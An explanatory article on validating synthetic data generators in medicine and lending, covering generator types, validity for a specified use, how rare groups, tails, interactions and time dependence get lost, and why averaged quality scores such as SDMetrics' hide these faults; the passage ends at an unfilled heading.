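# Validating synthetic data generators before use in medicine and lending

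## What a synthetic data generator is and when its output is valid

A synthetic data generator is a model or procedure that produces artificial records to stand in for real ones. An analyst usually fits it to a table of real records, with one row for each patient or loan, and then draws as many new rows as needed. The new rows have the same columns as the real ones, so analysts can use the same software and calculations on them. Public bodies already release such tables. Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, list examples from the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, English cancer records, French hospital data and Israel's registry of live births.

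The downstream analysis is whatever someone later computes from the synthetic rows, such as a risk model, a treatment effect or a default rate. Ideally, it gives the same result as it would have on the real data.

### How the main kinds of generator work

A generator has to reproduce both the marginal distribution of each variable and the joint distribution of all of them. A marginal distribution describes one variable's values alone, for instance how many patients are 50, 51 or 52 years old. The joint distribution describes all the variables together, including how blood pressure changes with age.

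Copula models treat each variable's distribution separately from the dependence between variables. Faul, Spycher and colleagues (2026), in *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation*, apply them to data on 359 women aged 40 to 69 from the university hospital in Bern. The analyst first estimates each variable's cumulative marginal distribution F̂ⱼ and uses it to convert every value to a scale from 0 to 1, uⱼ = F̂ⱼ(xⱼ). The analyst then models the dependence between the variables by fitting a copula, a joint distribution with uniform marginals, to the converted values. To generate a patient, the program draws a point from the copula and converts each coordinate back through the inverse of F̂ⱼ. The best-known version, the Gaussian copula, describes all the dependence with one correlation for each pair of variables. These correlations are not enough to describe a population with several clusters,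 so Faul and colleagues use a mixture of Gaussians instead.

A chain of decision trees builds a record one variable at a time. *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data* (Chapelle and Sedki, 2026) describes a procedure in which the program draws the first variable, say age, from the real values. It then fits a tree that predicts the second variable from the first, sends the synthetic patient down the tree to a leaf, picks a real patient at random from that leaf, and copies that patient's value. The third variable depends on the first two, and so on. Chapelle and Sedki prove that a tree of any shape preserves the marginal distribution of the variable it generates, as long as the variables it starts from follow their real distribution. This holds even for a tree with a single leaf, which ignores the earlier variables and so produces a table with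 the right distributions of age and blood pressure but no relation between them. At the other extreme, trees with one patient per leaf can reproduce entire real patient records.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) consist of two neural networks trained against each other. One turns random noise into records, and the other scores records as real or generated. According to *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026), the characteristic failure of GANs is mode collapse, in which the output covers only part of the variety in the data. A variational autoencoder, another common neural generator, compresses each record into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it from them.

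Diffusion models add noise to real records and learn to remove it. After t steps of adding noise, a real record z₀ becomes zₜ = √ᾱₜ z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ shrinks towards zero as t grows. A network learns to predict ε from zₜ. To generate a new record, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step.

Language models can also generate tables. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) describes one method that writes each row as a sentence, trains a large language model further on those sentences, and has it complete new ones. Mathematically, this resembles the chain of trees, since each new piece of the record depends on the pieces before it.

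SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, generates data without fitting a distribution. It takes a rare case, such as a fraudulent payment, finds a similar rare case, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them. It therefore never generates a kind of fraud that lies outside the cases already on file.

Rule-based patient simulators start from medical knowledge. Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, describe mechanistic models, which are systems of differential equations for physiological processes. Pilgram and El Emam mention generators that use published summary statistics and risk calculators. Developers can build these simulators without a hospital's own records, so the simulated patients may not resemble that hospital's patients.

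### Three uses

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, distinguish three purposes, and success means something different in each.

One use is to share synthetic data in place of real data that privacy rules keep closed. Pilgram and El Emam describe a study of 90,514 COVID-19 cases from Ontario, in which researchers generated synthetic cases with a chain of decision trees to test whether outsiders could study those instead of the real ones. In finance, money launderers move payments through several institutions. An expert group convened by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) therefore proposes, in the FCA's *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), that institutions share synthetic transactions to train models that detect laundering.

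Synthetic data can also be used to enlarge a training set. Kulynych and colleagues cite work by Ktena and others, who used diffusion models to produce medical images of groups with few labelled examples. Classifiers trained on real and synthetic images together were more consistent across groups and did better at new clinical sites. For a card issuer, the scarce class is fraud, which the FCA group puts at typically below 0.2% of transactions, and synthetic frauds can fill out the sample. The output is valid for this purpose if L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base), meaning that a model trained with the synthetic records makes smaller errors on the population Q, where it will operate, than a model trained without them. The records don't have to replicate anything. The FCA group says that adding synthetic frauds "works well". Kulynych and colleagues are more cautious about generators fitted only to the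 data they are meant to enlarge, because such generators have no new information about Q. They cite studies that found at most modest gains over simpler methods such as SMOTE. The generator that produced the medical images had also been trained on outside collections.

The remaining purpose is to make an estimate less uncertain by reducing its variance. Some cancer trials recruit too few patients, so El Kababji and colleagues, whose work Kulynych and colleagues examine, add synthetic patients to the real ones before estimating the treatment effect. A lender with only a few hundred loans of a new type could in principle add synthetic borrowers to estimate the default rate more precisely. The augmented estimate should have a smaller mean squared error than the estimate from real data alone. But the trialists can't check whether it does, because they would need to know the true effect, which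 the trial was run to estimate.

### Fidelity, utility and privacy

Fidelity is how closely the distribution of the synthetic records matches that of the real ones, and it can be assessed without knowing how the data will be used. Utility depends on the use, because it is how closely the results of a given task done with synthetic records match the results of the same task done with real ones. In the Ontario study, the task was to predict death. A model trained on real cases reached an area under the curve of 0.945 (the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor), and a model trained on synthetic cases reached 0.940. Privacy concerns what someone can learn from the synthetic data about the people in the original data. Kulynych and colleagues say that the result of any attack on the synthetic data should look the same whether or not a given person's record went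 into the generator.

People often judge synthetic data by reading some of it, and a realistic-looking record is evidence of none of the three.

Checking whether individual records are plausible is not enough to establish fidelity, because a generator can leave out whole groups of patients. A generator in mode collapse, for example, could produce thousands of believable patients who are all men in their sixties. In *Enhancing Early Prediction of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Through Data Augmentation*, senior obstetricians scored real and synthetic records from 1 to 4 for clinical plausibility without knowing which was which. Such scores can expose an absurd record, but they cannot reveal a missing group because it has no records to score. *Anonymization and visualization of health data and biomarkers* reports finding women with prostate cancer in its synthetic data and adding rules that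 reject such cases after generation. Rules of this kind cannot restore missing groups either.

Synthetic records can look realistic but lack utility because the relationship between their fields is wrong. For example, a natural-sounding note about suicidal thoughts would do harm in a training set that labels it "no suicidal behavior". *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* therefore checked realism and labels separately. Five psychologists judged whether each of 40 texts, half of them synthetic, could have come from a patient, and then assigned it a diagnostic category without seeing the intended one.

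Synthetic tables that are hard to tell from real ones can be a sign of poor privacy. If a generator reprinted its training records, it would disclose everyone in them, and a judge could only guess which tables were real. Slokom and colleagues asked language models to tell real tables from synthetic ones, and they treat accuracy near 50%, the level of guessing, as evidence of privacy.

### Validity for a named use

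None of these three words yet says when a conclusion drawn from synthetic records is sound. For the sharing of stand-ins, Kulynych and colleagues give a formal condition. Let S be the real dataset, S̃ a synthetic one drawn from a generator fitted to S, and f an analysis, which may be anything from a count to the training of a model. Let F_use be the set of analyses that the recipient wants to run. The generator is valid for that set if

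f(S) ≈ f(S̃) for every f in F_use,

where ≈ means that the two results are close with high probability over the generator's randomness. One lucky draw does not count. How close is close enough depends on the decision at stake, and somebody has to fix it.

Under this condition, a generator's output can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Suppose a lender holds 10,000 loans, half of them to self-employed borrowers. The default rate is 6% for the self-employed and 2% for the others. When the single-leaf chain of trees described above is fitted to these loans, it produces synthetic data with an overall default rate of about 4%, which is correct. It also produces a rate of about 4% in each group, which is wrong for both. The synthetic data is therefore valid for forecasting total losses but not for setting interest rates by type of employment, and a single quality grade could not show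 this difference.

High fidelity makes validity more likely, but the two are not the same. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes six layers between synthetic data and clinical value, from statistical fidelity to the effect on clinical decisions, and warns against using "fidelity" and "validity" interchangeably. The condition for validity is also limited because its benchmark is S, not the population. If a hospital recorded few patients from some group, a valid synthetic copy of its data will also contain few of them.

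Whether synthetic data can be shown to be valid depends largely on whether anyone can write down F_use in advance. Sometimes this is easy. A statistics office that releases synthetic census records knows which population tables people will compute, and a bank may want the data only to fit a fraud model of a specified form. Kulynych and colleagues call this narrow-purpose sharing, and for simple analyses, such as counts over combinations of a few variables, some methods guarantee validity by construction. F_use can't be written down in advance for the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for reusing medical records across borders. Its users will do epidemiology, drug development, health-system planning and much else, and they will choose their analyses after the data arrive. Kulynych and colleagues argue that users in that setting can't tell whether a finding from synthetic data reflects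 the real records.

Pilgram and El Emam sound more hopeful. They write that one need not know the later analysis to train a generator, because generators capture many of the patterns that typical analyses rely on. The two positions are less far apart than they look. That most ordinary analyses replicate is a claim about averages, and Pilgram and El Emam offer experience with health data in its support. A researcher with one particular analysis needs to know about that one, and they too hold that performance on the actual task matters most in the end. (Kulynych and colleagues add that a data holder able to check every analysis could simply publish the results, and that accuracy on too many analyses destroys privacy.)

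### The vocabulary of testing

Checking the condition requires real records, preferably held-out data, which the analyst sets aside before fitting the generator and uses only for checking. Without held-out data, a generator that had memorised its training records would get a perfect score. The FCA group likewise asks that an improvement in a fraud model show up on a holdout sample, ideally of real data alone, even if that sample is small.

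But a small sample can hide a large error. Suppose 2% of real patients suffer a certain complication and only 1% of synthetic patients do. A tester compares 1,000 held-out real patients with 1,000 synthetic ones and finds 20 cases against 10. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the complication is equally common in both sources. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, and here it is about 0.07. Testers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so this generator passes even though it produces the complication half as often as it should.

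Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. With 1,000 records on each side, the power to detect this halving is about 45%. With 10,000 on each side, it exceeds 99%. We can therefore learn little about a generator from a high p-value unless we know what size of fault the test was likely to detect.

### Why the test has to come before the use

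The case for testing first has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Generators lose features of the data. Abdel-Azim and colleagues note that generative models are often misspecified in practice, and that the error can distort single variables, the dependence between them or the tails.

2. The synthetic samples alone do not show which features are gone. A reader may spot an impossible record, but to notice that something is absent one must know from elsewhere that it should be there. Even routine comparisons can fall short. In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, models trained only on synthetic patients predicted chronic kidney disease about as well as models trained on real ones, yet separate analyses by sex turned up inconsistencies that the standard metrics had not revealed.

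3. Some of the losses change decisions. A lender who prices loans from the file in the example above would charge self-employed borrowers too little and everyone else too much. Other losses are harmless for the purpose at hand, and premise 2 means that the user cannot sort the one kind from the other by looking.

4. So somebody with access to real data must compare the generator with them, on the analysis it is to serve, before anyone relies on the output. The expert group's second report, the FCA's *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), suggests the same order of work: state the end use and its limits at the outset, then check the synthetic data against thresholds fixed in advance.

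## What samples can be missing, and the errors that follow

A missing feature is a property of the real population that the synthetic records lack, such as a group of patients, a range of extreme values or a link between variables. Cleaning the real data removes a few features before the analyst fits the generator. Others disappear during fitting or when the program draws rows from the generator.

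### Rare groups

Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, define mode collapse as a case where some event A, such as belonging to a certain group, has P_data(A) > 0 in the real data but P_G(A) ≈ 0 in the generator's output. They fitted a GAN and a variational autoencoder to a public table of 30,000 credit card clients. In four columns, the autoencoder never produced some of the categories. Those categories held 0.058% of the real data, or about 17 clients. When they were put back, the average distance between real and synthetic columns changed by only 0.0245 on a scale from 0 to 1. But without them, an analyst could not have calculated the default rate in any of those categories from the synthetic data.

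The cause of missing samples depends on the type of generator. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a GAN can drop a small group while its overall scores stay good. A simple variational autoencoder encodes all records into a single bell-shaped distribution, which blends distinct groups together. Diffusion models aren't guaranteed to cover small groups either. When a user requests a particular group from one, the guidance scale controls how strictly the output follows the request, and a high setting can produce typical members of the group with too little variety.

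A group can also be missing from a sample because it is rare. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, a training table of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing nobody with it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Even a generator that has learned the disease's exact frequency runs the same risk when it draws 1,000 synthetic patients. Drawing more rows reduces that second risk, but it can't add a disease that the training table never contained.

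Generators can also underrepresent large groups. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compares three GANs fitted to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. CTGAN produced far too few white patients who survived, especially older women. HealthGAN produced almost the right number, and MedGAN produced enough or too many. White survivors are a large group in that database, so testers can't check only minorities. The differences between the GANs also mean that a good result for one generator is weak evidence about another.

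### Tails and extreme values

The tails of a distribution are its extreme values, such as the costs of the most expensive patients. *TailBooster* (Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra, 2026), a study using US flight records, attributes the loss of tails to the way GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models learn. Most of their training data lies in the dense middle of the distribution, so they can do well in training while representing the extremes poorly. Asking the finished generator for extreme cases doesn't solve this, because it adds no training examples. Aly and colleagues therefore trained separate generators on the extremes. Prediction models that used the resulting flights made errors 47–49% smaller on extreme air times than models trained on ordinary synthetic flights. Some of that gain may have come from removing impossible flights, which was also part of the procedure.

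Analysts sometimes remove the tails themselves. In *Synthetic Survival Data Generation for Heart Failure Prognosis Using Deep Generative Models*, Puttanawarut, Fongsrisin and colleagues (2025) clipped all values to limits set by a cardiologist before fitting five generators to the records of 12,552 patients from a Bangkok hospital. Clipping removes typing errors, but also genuine values beyond the limits. Privacy protection can have the same effect. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the output. Abdel-Azim and colleagues note that standard methods for estimating a mean under this guarantee clip the values before adding noise, and that the resulting bias is one of the drawbacks of the guarantee.

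Synthetic data that omits the tail of a skewed distribution distorts the mean. Suppose 99% of patients cost a hospital €2,000 each and 1% cost €200,000. The mean is €3,980. Without the expensive 1% it is €2,000, so a budget based on the synthetic patients would cover about half the bill, even though the median would be correct.

Losing extreme records can even improve a generator's test scores. On a table of 70,000 cardiovascular patients, Yavo and colleagues measured how tightly real patients cluster around each record. The variance of this local density was 30.7 for the real data and about 6.3 for the synthetic data, so the synthetic data had fewer very dense clusters and fewer isolated patients. Several simple classifiers predicted real outcomes better after training on the synthetic patients, some by 5–8%. Yavo and colleagues suggest that the smoother data made simple decision rules easier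 to fit, but caution that the smoothing may have removed some rare or borderline patients.

### Interactions among three or more variables

Two variables interact when the effect of one on an outcome depends on the value of the other. Seeing an interaction therefore requires a table of at least three variables, the two that interact and the outcome. A table of k variables is called a k-way marginal. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) describes a family of generators, based on graphical models, that approximate the joint distribution with a collection of marginals, most of them small. An interaction that shows up only in a table larger than any in the collection can be missing from the synthetic data.

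Suppose half of all patients receive treatment A and half carry genotype B, independently of each other. The risk of harm is 10% for patients with both or neither, and 30% for patients with only one.

| Patients | Share | Real risk of harm | Risk in synthetic data that match every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers, treated | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Carriers, untreated | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Non-carriers, treated | 25% | 30% | 20% |
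| Non-carriers, untreated | 25% | 10% | 20% |

The average risk is (10% + 30%) / 2 = 20% for treated patients, and it is the same for untreated patients, carriers and non-carriers. Tables of one or two variables therefore show no association, and a generator that matches them all can produce data with no treatment effect. In the real data, treatment triples the risk for non-carriers and cuts it to a third for carriers. A doctor who saw this would treat only the carriers, which would reduce the share of patients harmed from 20% to 10%. The synthetic data would give the doctor no reason to make that change.

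The one- and two-variable tables do not determine even the direction of the effect. If the risk is 20% − δ when A and B are both present or both absent, and 20% + δ otherwise, any δ between −20 and 20 percentage points produces the same tables. The real population has δ = 10, and with δ = −10 the right advice for every patient would be the opposite. A generator that assumes no more structure than the pairs require produces δ = 0, as the Gaussian copula does here because all its correlations are zero. A chain of decision trees could in principle find the pattern, but a tree usually selects its splits one at a time. Since splitting on A alone or B alone brings no improvement, the tree may make no splits at all.

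*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of the dependence that appears only in the full table. The measure is the total correlation of all k variables, which is zero if the variables are independent, minus the largest total correlation among any k − 1 of them. In the treatment example, the total correlation is zero for every pair and about 0.05 bits for the three variables together, so all the dependence is in the three-way table.

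They also tested a harder version of this pattern on generators with differential privacy. The outcome depended on whether the number of positive features was odd or even, so every feature mattered. With five features, classifiers trained on the output of six established generators did no better than guessing. The generators could use tables large enough to hold all the variables, so a restriction to pairs did not cause the failure. Tran and colleagues attribute it to the noise added to protect privacy, because the number of quantities to estimate grows exponentially with the number of features and each estimate needs noise. Their own generator, which compares whole records instead of tables, reached an area under the curve of 0.8. The experiment does not show how generators without differential privacy would perform.

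Popular benchmarks would not have revealed the weakness. On three public tables that researchers often use, Tran and colleagues found that limiting a classifier to shallow trees, which combine only a few variables, typically lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, so there was little complex interaction to lose. *Generative Correlation Manifolds* (2025) makes a similar point about methods that researchers judge only by means and variances.

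### The dependence of outcome on treatment

A generator can get a treatment effect wrong even when the effect has the same direction for every genotype. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) lists three distributions that matter in treatment data: the patients' characteristics, the treatment assigned given those characteristics, and the outcome given the characteristics and treatment. Treatment effects come from the outcome distribution, but a generator can predict outcomes well and still get the effects wrong.

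Xu (2026), in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, shows why. Let W stand for a patient's characteristics and π(W) for the probability that such a patient receives treatment. Apart from unavoidable chance, a model's mean squared error in predicting the outcome is

E[Δₘ(W)²] + E[π(W)(1 − π(W)) Δ_τ(W)²],

where Δₘ is its error in the average outcome of patients with characteristics W, and Δ_τ its error in their treatment effect. The factor π(1 − π) is never more than 1/4, and it shrinks when nearly all patients or hardly any receive the treatment.

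In the genotype example, a model with no treatment effect is wrong about the effect by 20 percentage points for every patient. This adds 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 to its squared error, on top of the 0.15 due to chance. If only 5% of patients received the treatment, the same mistake would add about 0.002. Because correcting the mistake reduces prediction error so little, training to minimize that error may not correct it.

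Xu simulated patients with a true average treatment effect of 0.418 and fitted a language model to them. Classifiers trained on the synthetic patients predicted the original patients' outcomes well, but two standard estimators gave effect estimates of 0.475 and 0.510. Xu then used the language model only to generate patients' characteristics and fitted a separate model for the outcome. This cut the mean squared error of the worse estimator from 0.0108 to 0.0005. In simulations with a simple treatment effect, using the language model alone was sometimes more accurate. *OncoSynth* (2026) applies a similar division to cancer data.

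### Order, timing and repeated records

Many table generators draw each row independently. This is reasonable when each row is a different person, but hospitals and banks often keep one row per visit or per month. The generated data then lose the connection between one person's records.

Suppose 10% of borrowers are late with their payment in any given month, and a borrower who is late has a 70% chance of being late again the next month. Over three months, 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9% of borrowers are late every time. A generator that draws the months separately gets each monthly rate right but makes only 0.1³ = 0.1% of borrowers late three times running. A lender who counts three missed payments in a row as a default would expect about one-fiftieth of the true number. (In fraud detection, the order and spacing of payments may be the main clue.)

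Breaking the connection between a patient's readings also makes the data look more informative than they are. Ten blood pressure readings from one patient tell us less about the population than readings from ten patients. If the generator assigns one patient's readings to ten separate people, the analyst will overstate the precision of the estimate.

One way around this problem is to put a person's whole history in one row. The credit card table that Yavo and colleagues used has separate columns for six months of repayment status, so persistent lateness becomes an ordinary relation between columns. This layout is awkward when one patient has two visits and another has 200. The alternative is to model entire sequences, and Abdel-Azim and colleagues stress that such a model must preserve dependence over time as well as the distribution at each moment. Tests of this dependence are easy to leave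 out. Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues (2026), in *PSyGenTAB*, include a measure of timing in their formula for the usefulness of synthetic health data, but their main datasets are cross-sectional, so the measure cannot be applied to them.

### Censoring and patterns of missing entries

In survival data, many patients leave the study before the event of interest, such as death, happens. Their records are censored, which means we know only that the event had not happened by the time they left. A generator has to reproduce both the time in each record and whether that time ended in the event or in censoring.

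Suppose a study follows 50 patients for one year and another 50 for two. In the first year 10 die, five from each group. The 45 survivors in the one-year group then leave the study, and 9 of the remaining 45 die in the second year. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies each year's survival rate among patients still under observation, which gives a two-year survival of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If a generator recorded every survivor as followed for two full years, the analyst would count 19 deaths among 100 patients and report 81%.

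Puttanawarut and colleagues used measures designed for errors in synthetic survival curves. Optimism is the difference in expected lifetime between the synthetic and the real curve. Short-sightedness is how much earlier the synthetic curve ends than the real one, since an early end would hide late deaths. Of the five generators they tested, a diffusion model came closest to the real curves, with short-sightedness near zero.

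Blank entries carry information because doctors order tests for patients they worry about. In a hypothetical hospital, half of the patients are severely ill and 30% of them die, against 10% of the others. Staff measure lactate in 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, so mortality among patients with a lactate value is 26%. If a generator scattered the same number of blanks at random, that figure would be about 20%. The pattern is also lost if the analyst fills in the blanks before fitting the generator and keeps no record of where they were. Puttanawarut and colleagues kept a record by adding a column for each incomplete variable that marks which values were present. The share of blanks in their synthetic data agreed well with the real share, but a generator can match that share and still put the blanks in the wrong patients' records, as in the lactate example.

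### Impossible records and invented correlations

Generators also produce things that do not exist in the real population. Ilaty and colleagues look for them with a framework called FAITH, which scores a synthetic table R̃ against the real table R on four points, each from 0 to 1 in principle:

- Factuality is the share of records that break no logical or medical rule. A pregnant man breaks one.
- Alignment is 1 − ‖Corr(R) − Corr(R̃)‖ / d, where Corr is the matrix of correlations between pairs of variables and d a scaling factor. It falls if the generator invents a correlation, say between owning a pet and heart disease.
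- Integrity is the share of records that are not close copies of a real patient.
- Tracking is the share of records whose values stay within what occurs in the real data. Ilaty and colleagues call the others ghost values, such as a negative body mass index or an age of 200.

An impossible record is often a sign that the generator has missed a dependence between variables. Suppose half the patients are women and 6% of the women are pregnant, so 3% of all patients are pregnant. A generator that ignores the link between sex and pregnancy makes 3% of each sex pregnant. Deleting the pregnant men afterwards removes the impossible records, but the pregnancy rate among the women is still 3% instead of 6%. Puttanawarut and colleagues had to use a filter like this to remove records in which systolic blood pressure was not above diastolic.

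Some generators fail badly. Ilaty and colleagues fitted a language-model-style generator to 3,772 thyroid patients, and its output scored 0.00 on factuality, 0.00 on alignment and 0.09 on tracking. It scored 1.00 on integrity because the records did not resemble any patient. They attribute the failure to sparse data and strict medical rules in one place, and to the small number of patients in another. The number of patients can hardly explain it, since the same generator scored 1.00 on factuality and 0.94 on alignment with only 299 heart failure patients.

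Synthetic data can score highly and still contain subtler false patterns. The diffusion model in the study by Puttanawarut and colleagues had the best overall match on correlations, at 0.949 out of 1, but its data showed a statistically significant association between potassium and death in the opposite direction to the real one. Alignment also compares only pairs of variables. In the genotype example, all the correlations are zero in both tables, so the synthetic data without a treatment effect would score a perfect 1. Tracking counts any value above the largest real one as a fault, even if that value is possible, so it penalises a generator for extending a tail.

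### Inherited and added faults

The losses described so far are mostly faults that the generator, or the preparation of its data, adds. Others were in the real data from the start. Abdel-Azim and colleagues distinguish the population the analyst wants to know about, P_T, from the distribution P that the real records came from and the distribution Q of the synthetic ones. For any quantity θ, such as a default rate, the total error splits in two:

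θ(Q) − θ(P_T) = [θ(P) − θ(P_T)] + [θ(Q) − θ(P)].

The first bracket is the inherited fault, and the second is the added fault. A tester who compares synthetic records with real ones can detect only the added fault. This is true even if the real records were held out from training, because they also come from P.

Suppose 5% of a region's people live on islands and never reach the hospital whose records the generator learns from. Neither the synthetic data nor the held-out data will contain islanders, so the generator will pass the test. A generator that did include them would score worse. The tester needs an outside source, such as a census or a disease registry, to discover the gap. Cleaning causes the same problem, because if the tester compares the synthetic data with a table that someone has already clipped, the extremes are missing from both.

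The two faults can also cancel out. In the lactate example, mortality is 26% among real patients with a recorded lactate value but 20% among all patients. The generator that scatters the blanks at random gives 20% among synthetic records with a lactate value, which matches the figure for all patients. It still misrepresents the real data, because its blanks don't reflect the hospital's testing habits, so an analyst could not use them to study and correct for those habits.

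*Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* argues that a generator need not repair biases in the real data, because analysts can correct them afterwards. Analysts can give more weight to a group with too few records, but they can't do this for a group with no records at all. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* describes an alternative by Choi and others, who use a small unbiased reference sample to reweight the generator's training. This method also depends on data from outside the biased source.

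### When an omission is harmless

If an analysis depends on the joint distribution only through certain small tables, the synthetic data only has to get those tables right. A hospital can use the flat data from the genotype example to forecast the total number of harmed patients, because 20% are harmed in both the real and the synthetic data. A researcher can also use it to estimate the average treatment effect. Treatment adds 20 percentage points of risk for non-carriers and removes 20 for carriers, so the true average is zero, as in the synthetic data. But the flat data can't be used to decide whom to treat, because it omits this difference between carriers and non-carriers.

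In a less obvious case from Xu, the samples don't reproduce how doctors chose whom to treat. The average effect of a treatment depends on who the patients are and how they respond, but not on how doctors made that choice. A generator can therefore assign treatment at random and still be valid for estimating the average effect, but its samples would mislead anyone studying the doctors' choices.

If a generator leaves out a group that makes up a share p of the population and gets everyone else right, no overall proportion can change by more than p. The categories missing from the credit card data could therefore shift the overall default rate by at most 0.058 percentage points. This limit does not apply to the default rate within the missing group, or to averages of quantities like hospital costs, where a few people can account for half the total.

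These arguments only work if the analyst knows what the analysis depends on. For a count or an average, the formula shows this. But nobody can list in advance which interactions a neural network trained on the records will use, so the analyst can't call an omission harmless without training the same network on real data and comparing the results.

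## Routine quality scores and what they fail to detect

Most evaluations of synthetic data use a few scores that software can compute for any table. The software compares single columns and pairs of columns, then averages the results. Analysts often add one prediction task. *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, a systematic review, found that 96% of studies used descriptive statistics and 86% used prediction tests, but only 30% tested whether the synthetic data led to the same statistical inferences as the real data. *Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data* used 33 measures to choose a generator for a fall-risk dataset: 13 of fidelity, 19 of privacy and one of utility.

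### Single columns

A common score for numerical columns uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Let F_R(x) be the share of real values at or below x, and F_S(x) the same share for synthetic values. SDMetrics' *KSComplement*, a page in the documentation of an open-source scoring library, defines the score as

1 − maxₓ |F_R(x) − F_S(x)|,

so identical columns score 1. If a generator loses a tail and gets everything else right, the score falls by no more than the share of records in that tail. In the earlier hospital example, 1% of patients cost €200,000 each and the rest €2,000. A generator that leaves out the expensive patients scores 0.99 on cost, although the mean is wrong by about half.

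For categories, SDMetrics' *TVComplement* compares frequencies. With R_ω and S_ω as the real and synthetic shares of category ω, the score is

1 − ½ Σ_ω |R_ω − S_ω|.

If a category containing 17 of 30,000 clients disappears and the other categories grow in proportion, the score is 0.9994. Small errors in the categories' proportions could produce the same score even with no category missing, so the documentation recommends a separate coverage score for finding missing categories.

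Both scores ignore blank entries. If half of the real patients had no lactate value but every synthetic patient had one, the lactate column would still score 1 as long as the recorded values had the same distribution.

Single-column scores also don't measure how columns relate. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, show this by altering real tables. They give each value a 10% to 90% chance of being replaced by the value in the same column of another randomly chosen record. Each column keeps its distribution, but the relations between columns weaken as that chance rises.

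### Pairs of columns

For two numerical columns, SDMetrics' *CorrelationSimilarity* computes 1 − |S − R| / 2, where R is their correlation in the real data and S is their correlation in the synthetic data. In the documentation's example, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.22 and the score is still 0.64. If the correlation is 0.4 in the real data and zero in the synthetic data, the score is 0.8. The score also doesn't measure slope, so blood pressure could rise with age five times as fast in the real data as in the synthetic data and the score would be perfect if the correlation were the same in both.

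SDMetrics' *ContingencySimilarity* applies the category formula to every combination of values in two columns, after sorting any numerical column into bins, ten by default. Here is the calculation for the lender whose self-employed borrowers default at 6% and others at 2%, while the generator gives both groups 4%:

| Borrowers | Real share | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, defaulted | 3% | 2% |
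| Self-employed, repaid | 47% | 48% |
| Others, defaulted | 1% | 2% |
| Others, repaid | 49% | 48% |

The differences add up to 4 percentage points, and subtracting half of that from 1 gives a score of 0.98, even though the synthetic data has completely lost the relation between employment and default. The score stays high because few borrowers default, so even a large error in the default rate moves few records between cells.

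Since version 0.27.0, dated 29 January (SDMetrics, 2026), the library's standard report would exclude this pair. It now scores only pairs that have a correlation beyond ±0.5 or a Cramér's V above 0.3 in the real data. (Cramér's V measures the association between two categorical columns on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it is about 0.1.) The rule keeps unrelated pairs from inflating the average, because a generator that ignores all relations scores highly on them. But it also removes weak relations that matter to a lender, and a generator can now invent a strong correlation between unrelated columns without lowering its score.

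The library has no explicit similarity score for three or more columns, so its pair scores would miss the interaction in the genotype example. Platzer and Reutterer sort the values of each column into a limited number of groups, calculate the category distance for every combination of three columns, and average the results. For treatment, genotype and outcome together, the distance is 0.1 instead of zero, so this comparison detects the missing interaction. However, a table with 50 columns has 19,600 combinations of three, so if all the others matched, this distance would raise the average by only 0.000005.

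### Averaged percentages

The same dilution affects the overall "quality" percentages. In an example from SDMetrics' *Single Table API*, nine columns average 89.11% and their 36 pairs average 88.3%, for an overall quality of 88.7%. If one pair scored zero and everything else were perfect, the overall figure would be 98.6%. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Report* combines five measures, including column distributions and correlations, into a weighted score.

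Some choices in the calculation exclude rare groups before any averaging. In *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues at the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI keep only the ten most frequent categories of each column, so a generator that never produces the eleventh loses no points on that column.

Their framework does check for patterns over time. For each person, the program picks two successive records and compares how often each pair of values occurs in the real and synthetic data. This would detect the fault in the earlier late-payment example, where a borrower who is late has a 70% chance of being late again. Both payments are late in 7% of successive pairs in the real data, but in only 1% in synthetic data with independent months. The payment column therefore scores 88%. But if the table has ten columns and everything else is perfect, the overall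 accuracy is 99.6%. A reader who checks only that total would probably miss a fault that makes defaults fifty times too rare.

These packages also report the separate scores, which are more informative than the total. The SDMetrics documentation page *Quality* warns that statistical similarity and usefulness for a task "may or may not correlate".

### Train on synthetic, test on real

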